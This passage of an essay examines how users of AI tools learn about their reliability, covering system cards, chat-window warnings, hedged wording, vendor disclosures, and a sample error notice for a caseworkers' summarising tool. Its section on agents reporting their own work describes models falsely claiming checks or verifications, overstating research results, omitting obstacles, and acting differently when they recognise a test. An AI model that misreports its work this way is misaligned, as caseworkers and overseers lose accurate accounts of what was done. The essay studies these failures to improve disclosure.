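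It would be sensible for vendors to supply a test that buyers can run on their own patients. Epic, for example, could add a standard test to its software that runs the model silently for two months and then shows each hospital the model's catches, misses and false alarms there at several thresholds. A clinic too small to collect enough cases could pool its results with similar clinics. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector has already asked the US government for help evaluating AI tools. Shared testing of this kind would be a practical way to provide that help.

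Once a hospital has tested its tool, telling staff the results takes almost no extra work. A hospital with results like those in Boston could tell its nurses that about one flagged patient in seven has sepsis, so that they understand why so many alerts are false alarms and do not conclude that the system is broken. It could also tell them that a patient whose alerts are muted may still be getting worse, which gives them a reason to check on that patient.

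## What users of general-purpose AI models are told about reliability

A hospital can measure how often a sepsis alert is right because the alert does only one task. But a caseworker might use a general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2, Claude or Gemini to summarise a file, translate a letter, look up a rule and draft an assessment in one morning, and the model may be much more reliable at some of these tasks than at others.

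Information about these models' errors can reach users in four ways. The developer publishes a system card, a longer form of model card. The chat product displays a short warning that the AI can make mistakes. The model's answer may include a statement of uncertainty. A vendor that has built a product on the model, such as a tool that summarises case files, can also supply its own information.

### What system cards measure

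OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish documents of this kind for their leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of factual errors that used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns readers not to treat the results as error rates in ordinary use, because it deliberately chose conversations in which errors were likely.

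The test can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how often either is wrong at work. Every conversation in the test also comes from a user who complained about a mistake, so it may include few of the mistakes that nobody notices, which are the ones caseworkers most need to know about.

The card's medical results are just as hard to apply. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100. Answers earn points for meeting a list of criteria, so the score doesn't mean that about a third of them were wrong, as a doctor might conclude. OpenAI then deducts points for length, because long answers can earn more points without being more useful. Before that deduction, Astra's score was 68.2. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests.

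OpenAI does estimate how often some other things go wrong in ordinary use. In the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated from the pattern of real conversations that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would not. A plausible reason for the difference is that a reviewer can usually recognise harassment from the conversation, but also needs the file to find the errors in a summary.

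### Why one error rate is not enough

Even an agency with all the right files would have to decide whether to measure accuracy by statement or by summary. Suppose a summary contains 40 statements, each with a 99.5% chance of being correct, and that errors occur independently. A vendor could truthfully describe this tool as 99.5% accurate, even though about 18% of its summaries would contain at least one error.

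Reliability also varies from task to task in ways that are hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Developers may since have fixed these particular weaknesses. But as long as performance is uneven, a worker who has seen a model do a difficult task cannot assume it will manage an easy one.

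It is unclear whether people treat failures on easy tasks as a stronger warning than failures on hard ones. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues in which people bid to use a diagram-drawing tool, participants who had seen it fail on the simplest diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on the most complex bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with a tool that fails in ways a human wouldn't if they can see the pattern clearly. People readily rely on calculators, for example, which excel at arithmetic but can do nothing else. If this is right, telling users where a model fails would help, but the experiment did not test that.

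Users may not know which model they are using. GPT-5 originally sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Two caseworkers could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get answers from models with different error rates.

The models also change faster than most agencies could test them. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added information about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September. It then published an update on those two on 7 October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and a card for two more models on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Early testers of the November models complained that the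 models ended tasks too soon and gave confusing responses (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI believed that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements, in which case their warnings partly described a version that the public never used.

Better models create a further problem, because rarer errors take longer to find. A false sentence in a summary is usually as well written as a true one, so readers can't spot it by its style. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a summary against its file. If one summary in five contains a serious error, a caseworker checking summaries at random will find one every 50 minutes on average. If one in 200 does, finding each error will take about 33 hours. Few managers would pay for that much checking, and few caseworkers would stay alert throughout. Training alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since planted errors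 in ChatGPT's advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI training.

### The warning in the chat window

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all displayed a line near the text box saying that the assistant can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a similar warning on 400 online workers. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong by design.

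One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence. A fourth group saw only an argument for an answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

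| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |

The reminder did better than the earlier experiments on warnings would suggest. People who saw it rejected wrong advice more often without rejecting correct advice more often, and only this group had a significantly better ratio of well-placed to misplaced reliance than the group with plain advice. The reminder took almost no extra time to read. It was also the only format in which people gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following correct advice.

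This result is a weak basis for policy. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this ratio across both tasks, and only one was significant (p = 0.04), so it could easily be due to chance. None of the formats significantly improved participants' final accuracy. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% across all groups, but people would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

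Each participant also saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same warning every day will learn to ignore it, and suggest showing it only when errors are particularly likely. Participants had already worked on the question themselves, and the reminder was attached to each piece of advice, where it was hard to miss. But a caseworker who asks a chatbot for a summary has usually not read the file, and the warning may be at the bottom of the screen.

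### Doubt in the model's own words

A model's answers can also express doubt. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

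This is encouraging because a few words worked where many elaborate displays have failed. But if a model hedges on every answer, users only get another general warning.

Highlighting words to mark doubt can easily confuse people. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. But a word can have a low probability because a synonym would also fit, such as "big" for "large", and a false date can have a high one. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice did. They also became more confident after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones.

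The style of an answer can also hide uncertainty that shows in the model's own probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct, and compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

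When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's judgements became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's internal confidence is reasonably well calibrated. The study concerned people's beliefs about quiz-like questions, so it does not show that a caseworker would check a doubtful summary more carefully.

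Disclaimers that a model is not a substitute for a doctor have almost disappeared from models' answers to medical questions. In 2025 Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou tested several generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for the images.

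Developers have a reason to cut such caveats, because users find them annoying. OpenAI counts it as an improvement that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" to legitimate requests on sensitive topics. The loss may be small, since the disclaimer was a general warning. But a patient or nurse who used to see a reminder now often sees none, and may conclude that the answers have become safe. It would be better to replace the standard disclaimer with doubt about specific claims than to just remove it.

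### What the vendor adds or leaves out

Many frontline workers use a product that sends their documents to a model in the background, and never open ChatGPT at work. The vendor chooses the model and its settings, writes its instructions, and decides which parts of a file the model receives. Any of these choices can change the error rate, so the model developer's test results may not apply to the vendor's product.

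OpenAI's own tests show how much a model's instructions can affect how often it makes mistakes. OpenAI put models to work in simulated offices designed to provoke mistakes such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. The policy made less difference for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. A vendor that used GPT-5.6 Sol without such a policy would have been selling a much riskier product than a vendor that included one.

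Vendors' public statements seldom contain this kind of detail. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, praising the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". A lawyer can infer that Harvey found the new model better than the old one in early testing, but not how many unsupported assumptions Harvey's product will miss in a hundred contracts. Harvey may well know that number, since it tested the model on complex legal tasks.

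A buyer can't get this information from the developer, which has not tested the vendor's product. The buyer should ask the vendor which model version and documents it used in its tests, and whether it tested the finished product or copied the developer's figures.

### When a model reports on its own work

General-purpose models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves and then report on what they did. An agent might search three databases for a family's history and write a chronology for a caseworker. The agent's own report then becomes part of what the caseworker is told about the limits of that work.

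A false report can do more damage than an ordinary mistake. Suppose an AI agent is compiling a family's chronology for a caseworker and cannot open one of the databases. If it writes "I could not search the referral records", the caseworker will search them by hand. If it leaves this out, the chronology will look as if the family had no earlier referrals.

Developers have found agents misreporting their own work. Forkast reports a case from the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes two models' attempts to invent a better method for training AI. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method devised by humans and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated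 their results.

Newer models have improved in some respects. OpenAI tested how often its models made misleading statements after coding tasks, such as claiming to have run a check they had not run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models got a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra.

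According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A vendor that builds its own product on the models would have to write and test similar instructions. An agency that had learned to trust GPT-6 Astra's reports would also have had no reason to expect less complete ones after upgrading.

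It is hard to say how often such omissions happen at work. OpenAI chose its coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and ran its honesty tests without the standard instructions its products use to prevent such reports, so the rates in those products should be lower. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If a model reports more honestly when it recognises a test, its results will look better than its behaviour at work.

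When an AI agent reports some of its failures, users can find it harder to suspect the ones it leaves out. Suppose an agent that compiles case chronologies fails to reach a database in 5% of cases and reports four out of five of these failures. A caseworker who sees such a report every few weeks may reasonably conclude that the agent always reports its failures, but one chronology in a hundred will have an unreported gap.

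The software around the model keeps its own record of which files the model opened and which searches failed. A product could display that record beside the agent's report: "Opened 11 of 12 documents. Could not read: police letter, 4 pages." The caseworker could then see that the letter had not been read without relying on the model's account. The record would not show whether the model had understood the eleven documents it opened.

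### Distrust costs more when the model is better

Warnings, hedges and news stories about failures may simply make people more suspicious of AI. This suspicion does more harm as models improve. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the user made about four fewer correct decisions by rejecting 25 outputs at random. If the tool had been right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the same number of random rejections would have led to between seven and eight fewer.

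The experiment by Bo and colleagues gives a more realistic illustration. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighted words were 18 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice than people who saw plain advice, and 14 points less likely to follow correct advice. The second difference was not statistically significant, but suppose both are real and don't change as models improve. Consider 100 cases where the user and the model disagree.

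| Share of the model's advice that is wrong | Extra wrong advice rejected | Extra correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 7 |
| 10% | about 2 | about 13 |

With the better model, users reject seven pieces of correct advice for every extra piece of wrong advice they catch. The warning could still be worthwhile if following a wrong output does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as it might when a caseworker decides whether a child is safe. It would not be worthwhile for routine letters. An agency should therefore check that a warning it wrote for a much weaker model still does more good than harm before repeating it.

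### Rewriting "may contain errors"

The experiments directly support some ways of informing users, but support others only by analogy with different tools or tasks. None of the evidence in the table comes from caseworkers using a language model on real files.

| Lesson | Tested or extrapolated |
|---|---|
| Put a reminder to verify beside the answer | Tested on laypeople, with a benefit on one of two tasks |
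| Express doubt in the first person when the model is unsure | Tested on laypeople answering medical questions |
| Match the wording of an answer to the model's confidence | Tested for its effect on beliefs; extrapolated to decisions at work |
| Name the kinds of case in which the tool fails | Tested with image and review classifiers, with mixed results; extrapolated to summaries |
| State the model version and test date | Extrapolated from research on how updates affect users |
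| Show the software's record of what an agent opened | Extrapolated |

Suppose an agency's summarising tool displays the line "This summary may contain errors." To replace it, the agency asks experienced staff to compare 450 summaries with the full files and count serious errors, meaning those that could change a decision. It could then show its caseworkers this notice, in which all the figures are invented:

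> We checked 450 summaries against the full files and found a serious error in 3 of 150 summaries of typed documents (2%), 9 of 150 of email threads (6%) and 27 of 150 of scanned documents (18%). Of these 39 summaries, 26 left out an earlier complaint or injury, and nine attributed one person's words or actions to somebody else. Before you decide, we recommend opening every scanned document that the summary does not cite and checking who did what in the source of each allegation. We tested model version 4.1 from 14 to 25 September 2026, so these figures may be out of date if your screen shows another version.

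The new notice gives a caseworker with a spare hour a reason to spend it checking scanned documents, and describes what to look for. It tells caseworkers what to do rather than why scans cause errors, because the experiment with camouflaged soldiers suggests that an explanation alone might make people more forgiving of the errors.

The software can identify files that contain scans, so it could show only the relevant rate and instruction beside each summary and put the full notice behind a link. This would keep the message short and stop it from appearing in the same form every time. But caseworkers might take a low rate as permission not to check. An agency that could not tolerate the two per cent rate for typed documents in barring decisions would have to require a full check regardless of the notice.

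The figures are precise enough for this purpose. With 150 summaries of each kind, the true error rate is probably between 13% and 25% for scanned documents and between 1% and 6% for typed ones, so the agency can be confident that summaries of scans are less reliable. At ten minutes each, the checks would take one person about 75 hours, or two weeks. When the vendor changes the model, the agency could run the same files again, and checking the new summaries should take less time because staff would already have a list of the important facts in each file. If the agency can't retest at once, it should take down the old figures and tell staff that nobody has yet tested the new version.
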